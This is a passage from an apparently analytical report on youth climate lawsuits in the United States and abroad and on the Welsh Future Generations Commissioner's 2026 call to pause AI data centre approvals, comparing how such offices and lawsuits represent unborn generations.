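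The case went to a seven-day trial in 2023. That August, Judge Kathy Seeley struck down the limit and a related provision that stopped courts from blocking projects over climate objections. University College Cork's *Held v. Montana* notes that the state did not defend the second provision on appeal. The state argued that the limit had not caused the plaintiffs' injuries and that removing it would not relieve them. News From The States reported that the state also complained that Seeley had refused its request for a psychiatric examination.

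The Montana Supreme Court (2024) upheld her ruling on the limit by six votes to one in December 2024. The court held that the plaintiffs had standing even though, as the National Law Review points out, most of the climate damage in Montana comes from emissions elsewhere and many or all Montanans could claim the same injury. Redress was much simpler than in *Juliana* because the judges could tell the state to stop applying one law without having to design an energy policy.

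The Montana Supreme Court explains that the young people had also asked for a full account of the state's emissions, a plan to reduce them, an independent expert to review the plan and continued court supervision. Seeley had dismissed those requests before the trial.

Our Children's Trust says the state must now reduce its emissions, but the Supreme Court limited its decision to the review law. Agencies can no longer use the legislature's reason for refusing to consider greenhouse gases, but the ruling did not require them to reject any particular coal mine. A court ruling on Wales's five ways of working would have the same limit.

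Montana's legislature passed new laws on greenhouse gases in 2025. *A Changing Regulatory Climate in Montana*, a commentary by Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat of the law firm Crowley Fleck, says lawmakers took steps to implement the ruling, but agencies were still waiting for formal guidance. Our Children's Trust argues that the new laws prevent agencies from properly considering or regulating emissions, and that agencies rely on them to keep approving fossil fuel projects.

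Thirteen young people have challenged the new laws. They went directly to the Montana Supreme Court, which told them to start in a lower court. The original case took nearly five years from filing to final judgment, while the legislature needed only a few months to change the law again. The constitutional right survived, but the plaintiffs have to keep returning to court to enforce it.

### Hawaii and Wisconsin

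Hawaii's constitution also protects natural resources for present and future generations. A group of young people sued the state over emissions from its transport system, and the two sides settled in 2024. According to Our Children's Trust, the state's transportation department must eliminate emissions from ground, sea and inter-island air transport by 2045 and spend $40 million on public charging for electric vehicles by 2030. Twenty people aged 12 to 24 sit on a new council that advises the department every quarter.

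This resembles the kind of plan that the *Juliana* majority thought a court could not impose, but the judge in Hawaii didn't have to impose it because the government agreed to it. The law firm exaggerates the benefits when it says the settlement cuts projected sea level rise by two-thirds. The firm estimates that 190 million tonnes of emissions are at stake over twenty years, roughly what the world produces from fossil fuels in two days.

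In Wisconsin, 15 young people challenged state laws that they said limited what an energy regulator could consider when approving power plants and stopped it from requiring more renewable electricity. A judge dismissed the case on 23 April 2026. Our Children's Trust's *Court Dismissed Youth-Led Climate Case* (2026) says the court accepted the plaintiffs' account of their injuries as true but considered the dispute a political question, one the constitution leaves to elected politicians.

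According to Barry and Tigre, the court reasoned that Wisconsin's constitution gives energy policy to the legislature, and the judge could find no workable legal standard for deciding how much pollution or renewable energy was acceptable. The court also reasoned that ruling for the plaintiffs would replace the legislature's preferences with the plaintiffs' own and show disrespect for elected officials. The young people appealed in May.

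### A written right and a specific rule

The plaintiffs in Montana benefited from a constitution that explicitly protected the environment and a specific law for the judges to strike down. The other cases help show how much each advantage mattered.

| Claim | Written right to environmental protection | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Juliana* | No | Decades of federal policy | Lost on redress |
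| *Genesis* | No | Guidance on discounting | Lost on injury, causation and redress |
| *Lighthiser* | No | Three executive orders | Lost on causation |
| Wisconsin | Only for navigable waters | State energy laws | Lost as a political question; plaintiffs appealed |
| *Held*, review law | Yes | One restriction on agencies | Won |
| *Held*, wider plan | Yes | The state's total emissions | Lost before trial |
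| Hawaii | Yes | A state transport system | Settled |

The two parts of *Held* offer the clearest comparison because they involved the same plaintiffs, court and constitutional right. The plaintiffs succeeded in having one law struck down but failed to obtain a statewide plan. Specificity also mattered in Utah, where the state Supreme Court told seven young plaintiffs in 2025 to identify more precisely which government actions they were challenging. The plaintiffs responded with a new case, brought by ten young people, against oil, gas and coal permits issued since March 2025.

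The Wisconsin case suggests that plaintiffs need more than a specific law to challenge. As in Montana, the Wisconsin plaintiffs challenged laws that they said restricted what an agency could consider. But they had no general environmental right to rely on, and the judge thought he would have to invent a standard like the one Montana's judges found in their state constitution.

There are only a few cases, and the courts differ in other ways. The US Constitution's limits on federal courts do not bind state courts, so the Montana plaintiffs might have found it easier to establish standing whatever their constitution said. The Hawaii case shows that a specific rule is not always necessary if the government is willing to settle. But a written right helped there, because it gave the state a reason to fear losing.

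Even in Montana and Hawaii, whose constitutions refer to future generations, living people brought the cases. Those references did not give the unborn a representative, and the plaintiffs won protection for future generations only where they also had reason to seek it for themselves. A harm that no living child could yet feel would have been much harder to bring to court.

Another test will come from Pennsylvania, where thirteen young people, the youngest two months old when the case began, are challenging a permit to turn a former coal plant into a huge gas plant for an AI data centre. Under the state's constitution, its public natural resources belong to all the people, "including generations yet to come". The young people therefore have both a written right and a specific decision that a judge could cancel. At the end of 2025 they were still waiting for the state to respond.

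## Young people's climate cases in other countries

Young people have won court rulings in the Philippines, Germany, South Korea and Colombia over environmental harm that lies mostly in the future. The American standing test would probably have stopped several of these cases. The governments' responses varied much more than the rulings did. Germany's parliament passed a stricter climate law within three months of the ruling, while Colombian officials had not carried out most of the court's orders after nearly eight years.

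Young people's cases are a small part of climate litigation. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation*, count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, including 2,078 in the United States. Across all countries, at least 163 of the cases filed between 2015 and 2025 were what they call government framework cases, which challenge the ambition of a government's climate policy or its failure to carry it out.

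### The Philippines: suing for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, asking a court to cancel every logging licence in the country. They said they were also suing for generations not yet born. Several of them were the children of their lawyer, Antonio Oposa. According to their complaint, the Philippines had 16 million hectares of rainforest 25 years earlier, and only 850,000 hectares of old-growth rainforest were left. The government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares, more than four times that area.

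A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought it raised a political question, but the Supreme Court revived it in July 1993. In *Oposa v. Factoran* it held that people could enforce the constitution's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". It also held that the children could sue on behalf of themselves, their generation and future generations. The judges reasoned that each generation has a duty to preserve nature for the next, and that the children were performing this duty by defending their own right.

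The ruling cancelled no licences. It sent the case back for a trial, which the children's side never pursued. In *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity* (2003), the legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the case a Pyrrhic victory and pointed out that the court did not need to mention the unborn, since the living children could have sued on their own behalf. Logging licences became much rarer over the following years, but the environment department had begun cancelling them and restricting logging before the ruling.

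*Oposa* had a clearer effect on court procedure. Since 2010, the Philippine rules for environmental cases have let any citizen sue on behalf of others, "including minors or generations yet unborn". Marvic Leonen, a Supreme Court justice, criticised the idea in a 2014 case about an American warship that had run aground on a coral reef. He argued that unborn people can't choose who represents them or object to what that person says, yet the judgment could bind them. If he is right, a badly argued case could leave future people worse off than no case would.

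### Germany: who uses up the carbon budget

Germany's best-known climate case, named after the activist Luisa Neubauer, protected the future freedom of people who were already alive. The complainants included German children and young adults, people living on or near the coast, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 climate law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. The law aimed for climate neutrality by 2050 but set no targets for the years between 2030 and 2050.

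The Federal Constitutional Court based its reasoning on a carbon budget, as set out in its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For 2°C the figure was 1,170 billion tonnes. The German government's environmental advisers then calculated that Germany's share, based on population, was 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards for a limit of 1.75°C.

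The 2019 law allowed Germany to emit more than 6 billion tonnes of that by 2030, leaving less than a billion. At the rate permitted for 2030, about half a billion tonnes a year, the country would use up the rest in roughly two years, eighteen years before it was due to reach climate neutrality.

The court treated this as a threat to freedom. Heating a house, driving to work and running a factory usually still cause emissions, and the German constitution protects people's freedom to do these things. But Article 20a of the constitution also requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and the court held that this duty carries more weight as warming worsens. Once the carbon budget was used up, the state would have to forbid most activities that emit carbon dioxide. Each tonne the law allowed before 2030 therefore brought those restrictions closer.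 The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect" on the complainants' freedom.

This argument made the injury much easier to show. The complainants did not have to prove that a particular flood or heatwave would hurt them, because the harm came from German law itself. They also did not have to wait for the harm to occur, because nobody can undo carbon emissions. The court then applied the ordinary proportionality test. It held that one generation must not use up much of the carbon budget while bearing a small share of the effort if that would leave the next with a drastic burden.

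Yet the court did not find the 55 per cent target itself unconstitutional, because the carbon budget was too uncertain. The global budget could be 400 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and that is nearly the whole budget for 1.5°C. The judges therefore objected only to the gap after 2030, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to fill it. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, considers the order "rather limited" compared with the reasoning behind it.

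The German court accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but held that people who do not exist yet have no rights that anyone can enforce for them. It also refused to hear the two environmental associations that had joined the case. Future generations benefited from the case only through young people who sued on their own behalf.

Parliament amended the law on 24 June 2021. The amendment brought the deadline for climate neutrality forward to 2045 and added a target of cutting emissions by 88 per cent by 2040, according to *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, a case summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. The amendment also raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent, which the court had not required. Some ministers welcomed the ruling because it helped them win support for deeper cuts, and a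 federal election was three months away. But the European Union had raised its own 2030 target the previous December, so Germany would probably have had to make deeper cuts even without the ruling.

In 2024 parliament loosened the law. It kept the targets but removed the binding annual limits for transport, buildings and other sectors. Under the old rules, a minister whose sector exceeded its limit had to produce an emergency programme, and transport had repeatedly exceeded its limit. The government now looks at projected emissions across all sectors and has to act only after two forecasts in a row that the targets will be missed. This may be more efficient, since cutting a tonne of emissions from a power station helps the climate as much as cutting a tonne from cars, but it also makes failures harder to see and to blame on anyone. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and about 55,000 people, including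 Neubauer, have brought a new case.

### South Korea: a deadline missed by six months

South Korea's law had a similar gap. It required a 40 per cent cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030, but set no targets between 2030 and carbon neutrality in 2050. Young campaigners filed the first of four complaints in 2020. Another, filed in 2022, listed 62 children, including a 20-week-old foetus nicknamed Woodpecker, who was a toddler by the time of the ruling.

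On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) held that the provision on targets did not conform to the constitution, but left it in force and gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to amend it. The judges found that the missing targets shifted too much of the burden to the future and left people's right to a healthy environment underprotected. Like the German court, they did not strike down the 2030 target.

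Parliament missed the deadline. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* attributes this partly to elections and political instability, which included a president's brief declaration of martial law and his removal from office. The climate minister told reporters in June 2026 that the parties and the ministries had also failed to agree, according to 김 (2026), in *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야*. Parliament finally passed the amendment on 26 August. It set a range for each target year, measured as a cut from 2018 emissions:

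| Year | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 90% |

The government must also draw up a plan for cutting emissions every five years, as 최 (2026), in *정부, 5년마다 탄소감축 로드맵 의무화*, reports.

The lower figures follow a straight line from 2018 emissions to zero in 2050, while the upper ones require deeper cuts early. If emissions fall steadily between the target years, the lower path would let South Korea emit about a quarter more between 2030 and 2050 than the upper one. According to 한겨레21's *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), the main regulations, including the emissions trading scheme, follow the lower figures.

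Parliament had asked a panel of about 300 randomly chosen citizens, and 77.9 per cent preferred the earlier cuts, as did 75 per cent of a separate group representing future generations. A coalition of climate campaigners called the upper figures a deception because only the lower ones have legal force. International IDEA considers that parliament has now carried out the court's order. Parliament has filled the gap the judges identified, but it chose the path that postpones more of the work, and the judges had objected to the gap because it would postpone work.

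### Colombia: an order to save the Amazon

The Colombian Supreme Court went much further than the German or Korean judges. In 2018, 25 people aged 7 to 25 filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting individual rights, arguing that the government was failing to stop deforestation in the Amazon. A lower court said this was the wrong procedure for a problem that affected everyone. The Supreme Court of Colombia (2018) disagreed, reasoning that nobody can enjoy life, health or water without a healthy environment.

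Colombia's government had promised under the Paris Agreement to reduce net deforestation in the Colombian Amazon to zero by 2020, but the country's forest loss rose by 44 per cent in 2016, to 178,697 hectares, of which 70,074 were in the Amazon. The judges wrote that the unborn "also deserve to enjoy the same environmental conditions that we have". They held that the environmental rights of future generations limit what people alive now may do, and recognised the Amazon itself as having rights.

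The court ordered a national plan against deforestation, an "intergenerational pact" for the Amazon, new land-use plans from municipalities there, and action by the regional environmental agencies. ESCR-Net's *STC 4360-2018* notes that officials had only four or five months for each plan. By July 2018 the environment ministry had held five workshops.

Mongabay's *Why the Amazon can't be saved by courts alone* (2026) reports that nearly eight years later, more than 90 state agencies had become involved and the government had created a national council on deforestation, but only one of the four main orders showed significant compliance. The pact remained largely unfulfilled, and nine of 61 municipalities had updated their land-use plans. One of the article's two writers works for Dejusticia, the group that supported the young plaintiffs, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the case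 achieved.

They blame the ruling's design as well as the government. It relied on municipalities and regional agencies, although Indigenous governments run much of the region. The judges also asked the state to control land even though they recognised that armed groups there had long been stronger than officials.

The Colombian Amazon lost about 109,000 hectares of forest in 2020, when the loss should have been zero. Deforestation fell sharply by 2023, but observers partly credited a guerrilla group that had told farmers to stop felling trees. Deforestation rose again in 2024.

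### Two rulings on one day

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women but dismissed as inadmissible *Duarte Agostinho*, a case brought by six young people from Portugal. The applicants had lived through severe heat and the deadly forest fires of 2017. They sued Portugal and 32 other countries together because all of them contribute to global warming.

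The European Court of Human Rights rejected a case brought by six young people from Portugal without deciding whether they counted as victims. Their claims against other countries failed because the European Convention on Human Rights generally protects people only against a state that has authority over them. If emissions alone created that authority, people anywhere in the world could bring claims against any of the convention's members. Portugal did have authority over the six, but the claim against it failed because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

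The Swiss association, KlimaSeniorinnen, had sued only its own government and had first spent years losing in the Swiss courts. It had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73, and relied on evidence that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. Four members also applied as individuals, but the court rejected their applications. It held that an individual must be intensely affected by climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection. The women had suffered in the heat, but they had not shown that ordinary precautions would fail to protect them.

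An association did not have to meet that test, but it had to exist lawfully in the country, include defending people threatened by climate change among its purposes, and be genuinely able to represent them. The judges did not want to let every affected person sue, because then anyone could challenge any climate policy, but limiting claims to the most badly injured would have excluded almost everyone. They also observed that the people who will suffer most from present decisions have little say in them, and that joint action may be their only way to be heard.

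The six Portuguese applicants might therefore have lost even if they had gone to their own courts first, unless they could show unusually severe effects or had formed an association. In Germany, they would have had a better chance as individuals than as an association. Neither the German court nor the Strasbourg court let anybody enforce rights belonging to the unborn, and the Strasbourg judges noted that states owe their duties under the convention to people now alive. But an association can replace its members as they age, so it is better suited than any single plaintiff to monitoring a government for thirty years.

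The court found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The country had missed its 2020 emissions target and had never calculated a national carbon budget.

### How the Paris goal became a duty at home

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its members to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country decides its own contribution, and no international body can punish one that does too little. Plaintiffs have turned to national courts for enforcement instead. *Avoid, Align or Contest?* (Nollkaemper 2025) examines 148 national cases in which plaintiffs relied on international climate agreements.

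The connection between political commitments and legal duties was closest in Germany. Article 20a of the constitution does not mention a temperature, but parliament named the Paris Agreement's temperature goal as the basis of its 2019 climate law. The court took this as parliament's own definition of what the constitution required, and measured the rest of the law against it. In Colombia, the judges treated the promise of zero deforestation as an obligation the state was neglecting. The European Court of Human Rights used international climate agreements to work out what the right to private and family life required of Switzerland.

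Governments often reply that their emissions are too small to matter. Germany produces about 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, but its Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument. It said the Paris Agreement depends on each country trusting the others to do their part, so a country that holds back gives the others an excuse to do the same. The foreign rulings it cited included the Ninth Circuit's in *Juliana*, a case the young American plaintiffs had lost on other grounds.

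In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave its opinion on what states owe one another on climate change. A group of Pacific law students had started the campaign for it in 2019, and the government of Vanuatu took their idea to the UN General Assembly. The court unanimously concluded that:

- 1.5°C is now the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement.
- A country is not free to promise whatever it likes. Its contribution must reflect its best efforts and help to make the 1.5°C goal achievable.
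- States also have a duty under customary law, which binds countries outside the treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate. This matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.
- Failing to act on emissions, for example by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new production, can be a breach of international law. A state responsible for one may have to stop and pay compensation.

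The judges also said that fairness between generations should guide how states interpret these duties, but they did not give future generations a claim of their own. A state can demand that another state stop a breach even if the breach has not specially injured it, so in principle one government could speak up for people another is putting at risk.

The opinion isn't binding, and International IDEA describes the gap between such rulings and practice as a problem of governance more than of law. The opinion will probably be most useful in national courts, where a government can no longer easily argue that the size of its climate pledge is entirely up to it. The Hague District Court has already held the Dutch government to the 1.5°C goal, in a case brought by Greenpeace and eight people from the Caribbean island of Bonaire. The court found that the Netherlands was not making a fair contribution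 and had discriminated against the islanders by failing to prepare Bonaire for climate change. The government has appealed.

### Do governments obey?

Setzer and Higham identify 215 climate cases against governments since 2015 that reached a country's highest court. They judge that more than half ended well for climate action. But emissions can stay the same after a favourable ruling, and they warn that judgments "do not automatically translate into policy change". Their studies of South Korea and New York State show that carrying out a ruling takes lasting political will and further legal work.

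Governments seem to obey court rulings most readily when they can do so by passing a law. The German and Korean parliaments each had to write targets into a statute by a certain date, and anyone could check whether they had. Colombia's government had to get dozens of councils and agencies, as well as people who profit from clearing land, to change what they did. Deadlines helped only a little. The Korean parliament missed its deadline without penalty, and Germany's acted eighteen months early because its politicians wanted to.

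Setting targets is also easier than cutting emissions. A minister who votes for an 88 per cent reduction by 2040 will probably have retired by then, and the 2024 loosening shows how a government can keep its targets while weakening the rules meant to achieve them.

In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough and accused the judges of the European Court of Human Rights of activism. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises how states carry out the court's judgments. In March 2025 it asked Switzerland for more evidence, including on its carbon budget. The committee can keep asking, but it cannot force Switzerland to adopt a carbon budget.

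### Are the judges making policy?

The Swiss parliament's complaint that the court overreached is common. Tim Eicke, the only judge to dissent on Switzerland's climate policy, also thought his colleagues had gone well beyond what the convention allowed. Judges who rule on energy and transport policy are helping to decide who pays for it, and voters can't remove them if they decide badly.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave the fullest reply. It argued that politicians work to election cycles and that future generations "naturally have no voice of their own" in current politics. Article 20a exists to correct this, the court said, and would be pointless if each parliament could decide what it meant. But the judges also said that courts should not normally turn the article into temperature limits or emission figures, and in this case they had held parliament to a goal it had chosen.

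The German judges also made decisions about emissions limits more democratic in one respect. Germany's 2019 climate law had left the limits after 2030 largely to government regulations, and the judges ruled that parliament had to set the main figures itself, in public debate. The Korean judges reached a similar conclusion. The Strasbourg court acknowledged that judges can't replace elected politicians, but added that democracy means more than the will of the majority.

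These replies are convincing when a court enforces a standard that politicians have already set, but less so when it decides how to share a burden between generations. Somebody could argue that it is fair to leave the harder cuts to people in 2040 because they will have better technology and more money. The German court answered that the technology may not arrive in time unless the law gives companies a reason to develop it now. That is plausible, but it is an economic forecast, and the judges never said how heavy a future burden would be too heavy. Colombia's court is the most exposed to the objection, because it decided which plans officials should write and how quickly.

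*Let the Courts Decide?* (Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that litigation can make governments more accountable, but that relying on it too much risks a political backlash. It also warns that people may lose faith in democracy when governments ignore the rulings. Some of the backlash has begun. Setzer and Higham classify about 12 per cent of the climate cases filed in 2025 as attempts to obstruct climate action, and New Zealand's government plans a law to shield companies from climate claims.

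Germany's parliament can still retreat from the Paris goal, but the court said it would have to do so openly, through a new law, and justify the change under Article 20a. Voters would then at least know which politicians had supported the retreat.

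## The Welsh commissioner and AI data centres

On 20 November 2026 Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, called for a pause on approving new AI data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI systems. He wanted the pause to last until Wales had national guidance and safeguards, and decisions on data centres to follow the 2015 Act, according to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. Campaigners had already asked for a similar pause, mainly because of the electricity and water data centres use. Walker's proposal concerned approvals for new buildings, so it would not directly limit what AI systems can do.

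### The growth zones

In 2024, data centres in Wales could draw 154 megawatts (MW) of electricity, more than those in any other part of Great Britain except London, which could draw 1,048 MW. *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing by the Welsh parliament's researchers at Senedd Research, lists five planned developments: about 600 MW in Bridgend, 349 on Anglesey, 200 in Newport, and 150 and 148 at two sites in Cardiff. Together they would add about 1,450 MW, more than nine times what Wales had in 2024.

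The UK Government is encouraging this growth through AI Growth Zones, areas where it tries to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. It announced one for north Wales on 13 November 2025, alongside new nuclear reactors at Wylfa on Anglesey, and one for south Wales eight days later. Microsoft and Vantage Data Centers are helping to develop the southern zone, which includes a former Ford engine plant in Bridgend.

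The UK Government says the southern zone could use more than 1 gigawatt by the early 2030s. One gigawatt is 13 per cent of the generating capacity Wales had in 2024. The zone would probably use a larger share of the electricity Wales produces, since data centres run day and night while wind and solar farms generate well below their capacity over a year. But developers may not get all the power they want. In May 2026 the queue for connections to the UK grid included about 173 requests from new data centres, for over 100 gigawatts in total, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, has said there are too many.

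Welsh ministers will also have to fit data centres into their carbon budgets, which cap emissions over five-year periods. Senedd Research reports that data centres could produce 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the UK's greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 to 2035, mainly because some of their electricity will not come from renewable sources. A data centre can therefore make it harder for Wales to keep a climate commitment, whatever the centre is used for.

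The main argument for the zones is economic. The UK Government expects the southern zone to attract £10 billion of investment and support at least 5,000 jobs, and the northern zone to support around 3,400. The job figures include temporary work, and a finished data centre needs few staff. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a campaign group, argued in March 2026 that the government's job estimates were inaccurate. Evidence from the United States suggests that data centres create local jobs, but fewer than their supporters claim.

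### The Welsh AI plan

The previous Welsh Government, led by Labour, welcomed both zones in the impact assessment for its first AI plan. It wrote that, because of the 2015 Act, "every decision on AI development and adoption must consider" future generations as well as immediate benefits. This would be a demanding rule if ministers applied it literally, but the assessment's section on long-term thinking does not apply it to any particular decision. Its three short paragraphs only state the principle and link the plan to the Act's goals and ways of working. The Act binds only Welsh public bodies, not the companies that develop AI or the UK Government.

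The assessment mentions risks to workers, human rights, the environment and wider society, and accepts that more use of AI could increase emissions. But the only specific precaution in its section on prevention is collecting data in both Welsh and English. That section focuses most on the danger that Wales might be "left behind" and miss out on funding, skills and better public services. The assessment doesn't discuss criminals misusing powerful AI, people losing control of it, or any other catastrophe.

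That is partly because the plan covers the use of AI in public services and business, and because AI policy is reserved to the UK Government. Even so, ministers had promised to consider future generations in every AI decision, and they could have explained which dangers they were leaving to the UK Government.

The previous government's assessment used the Act to support building data centres faster for long-term prosperity, while Walker used the same Act to support a pause. Someone born in 2060 might gain from a richer Wales and lose from a warmer climate, and nothing in the Act settles which should count for more.

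Walker's office was a member of the AI Leadership Group, which helped develop the plan along with councils, health bodies and housing associations. A second body, the Strategic AI Advisory Group, had members from Microsoft, the insurer Admiral, the Wales TUC and elsewhere, who took part in a personal capacity. In January 2026 a member of the Senedd asked how the government was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. In the Senedd's *WQ98006* (2026), the minister replied that the government would seek expert advice from the advisory group, including on environmental effects, and that officials were discussing cooling with data centre operators. The group's listed members included someone from a company helping to deliver the southern zone, but nobody from an environmental organisation.

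Walker had taken an interest in AI long before he called for a pause. His strategy for 2023 to 2030 made AI and digital technology an area of focus, according to KHub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary on a website for public servants. In the strategy, he saw potential for better health care, transport and education, and wanted AI to support human rights and fairness. He also listed a lack of infrastructure among Wales's weaknesses, though this may not have meant data centres. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, on his 2025 report, leads with the environment, poverty and ill health. Neither account made severe AI risk a leading theme.

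### Who decides on a data centre

Wales doesn't control AI policy, but it runs its own planning system. Councils decide most applications, though Welsh ministers can "call in" an important one and decide it themselves. Walker cannot intervene in planning decisions. He also did not make his call as a recommendation from a Section 20 review, so ministers have no legal duty to take reasonable steps to follow it.

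The commissioner asked for national guidance on data centres because Wales has very little. Planning policy in England and Scotland explicitly mentions data centres, but Welsh policy does not, so councils don't have to give any specific weight to the need for them. A council considering a single application would also struggle to judge whether Wales has enough electricity and water for all its data centres.

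National guidance could solve that problem, but it could also help developers, for example by telling councils to treat data centres as a national priority. Walker would therefore also need to win the argument over what the guidance should contain. Adam Price, a minister in the Plaid Cymru government that took office in May, has said it is crucial that Wales benefits from hosting data centres. He seems to want better terms for Wales more than fewer data centres.

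In early September, before Walker spoke, ministers issued a holding direction on a plan to replace a hospital park-and-ride site in east Cardiff with a data centre (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). A holding direction stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take over the application.

In November, Welsh ministers called in a huge data centre in east Cardiff, probably the same one, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) reports that opponents, who had feared councillors would follow council officials' recommendation, celebrated a victory. But a call-in only changes who makes the decision, and ministers may still approve the project. The call-in also came more than a week before Walker's announcement,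 so it was not a response to him.

### Supporters and opponents of a pause

CPRW, a charity that campaigns to protect the Welsh countryside, backed Walker in December. It wants ministers to pause approvals until they can fully assess the combined environmental impact of data centres (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Shipton describes Walker's proposal as covering all new data centres, while the commissioner's own headline mentions only AI data centres. The wider version would be easier to enforce, because under the narrower one a developer could describe a building as an ordinary data centre and install AI equipment later.

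The UK Government and the industry had stated their positions before Walker spoke. The UK has classed data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024. In September the senior Labour politician Andy Burnham rejected a Labour MP's request for a moratorium on them (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). He said he understood people's concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment.

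The industry's case is similar. HCR Law's *Data centre development in Wales will drive economy says round table* describes the law firm's Cardiff meeting for developers, investors and their advisers. The firm argued that data centre campuses could support more than 8,000 jobs, and that Wales might get a fairer share of the wealth than it sometimes did from mining and manufacturing. The jobs figure is close to the UK Government's total for both zones, so it is probably not independent evidence. A law firm that hosts developers also has an interest in more development.

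Proposals for a pause have gone further in Scotland, where 24 very large data centres were in the planning system. Campaigners, the Scottish Greens and councils including Edinburgh and East Ayrshire objected. The Scottish National Party's policy-making body, its National Council, then voted to support a temporary moratorium, and the Scottish Government was considering one, according to the IET's *Scotland mulls AI data centre ban as energy concerns grow*.

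### Local grievances or limited powers

Walker may have taken up data centres because people were already complaining about them. In September, Wilkinson-Dix (2026) asked in *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid* how the new government should respond to the industry's growth and the opposition to it. By late October, Friends of the Earth was collecting signatures for a moratorium through its petition *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*.

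The petition objected to the electricity and water that data centres use, and argued that they worsen extreme heat and air pollution, sometimes near communities that already suffer from both. It called for a plan showing how many data centres Wales can support while meeting its climate and nature targets. These complaints come from living people, many of whom can identify the source of the harm. A family kept awake by cooling fans, for example, knows which building to blame and which council approved it. The Scottish campaign shows that such people can get a pause onto the political agenda through councils and parties, without an official who represents the unborn.

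Still, it makes sense for a weak office to join a campaign that already has supporters. Hungary's deputy ombudsman could not take the groundwater rules to court himself, but his arguments succeeded after the President adopted them. Walker likewise needs ministers to act for him, and they are more likely to listen if voters make the same demand.

Another explanation is that planning was the only useful power available in Wales. The Senedd can't regulate AI companies, but Welsh ministers can refuse permission for the buildings those companies need. A commissioner worried about AI in general might reasonably start with data centres.

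Even so, a planning pause would be a poor way to make AI safer. The five Welsh projects amount to less than 2 per cent of the capacity that data centre developers have requested from the UK grid, so companies could build elsewhere. Planning conditions must also normally serve a planning purpose and relate to the development itself. A council can limit a data centre's noise, but it probably couldn't tell the operator how to test an AI model before releasing it.

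Both explanations could be true, because Wales's limited powers and the existing campaigns both gave Walker reason to focus on the same local harms. His earlier strategy somewhat supports the view that present concerns matter more to him. He could have warned about any danger from AI without legal powers, but according to KHub's summary the strategy concentrated on public services, skills and fairness. That summary dates from March 2024, and his priorities may have changed since.

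A pause could still help people not yet born. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted to power a data centre will stay in the atmosphere long after its computers are obsolete, and ministers can lift a pause more easily than they can remove a finished building. Future people would benefit mainly because people who live near the sites or care about the Welsh countryside want a pause too. If a danger came from AI systems themselves and nobody in Wales had yet felt it, Walker would have no local campaign to join and no planning application to oppose.

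## What the cases share, and who may speak for the unborn

Walker's call for a pause drew on campaigns that living people had already started. Most of the other offices and plaintiffs also relied on living people with their own reasons to act. The table compares the three offices and the two groups of lawsuits on the four questions drawn from Dai's and Olson's work.

| | Whose interest drives it? | Can it learn of a breach? | Can it make the government pay? | Can it survive? |
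|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, since 2016 | An official's duty | Can demand documents only during a formal review | Public bodies must answer review recommendations but can refuse them | Yes so far, though ministers appoint and fund it |
| Hungary, since 2008 | An official's duty, guided by complaints | Could demand documents; the deputy sees those in cases he joins | Could go to court until 2012; now needs someone else to bring a case | Lost its independence in under four years, but a deputy remains |
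| Israel, 2001 to 2006 | An official's duty | Could demand documents from most public bodies at any time | Could delay bills | No: parliament left the post empty after one term |
| Lawsuits in the United States | Living children and a law firm | Through evidence in court, once somebody is hurt | Yes, if a judge accepts standing and has a clear rule to apply | Most federal claims failed early; Montana's legislature changed the law again |
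| Lawsuits elsewhere | Mostly young people and campaign groups | Through published targets and emissions figures | Yes, most reliably when parliament only has to pass a law | The rulings stand, but governments can delay or loosen the laws that follow |

The lawsuits had more leverage than the offices, but the offices could look for problems before anyone was hurt. Only Hungary's first ombudsman could both demand documents and go to court, and he had those powers for less than four years.

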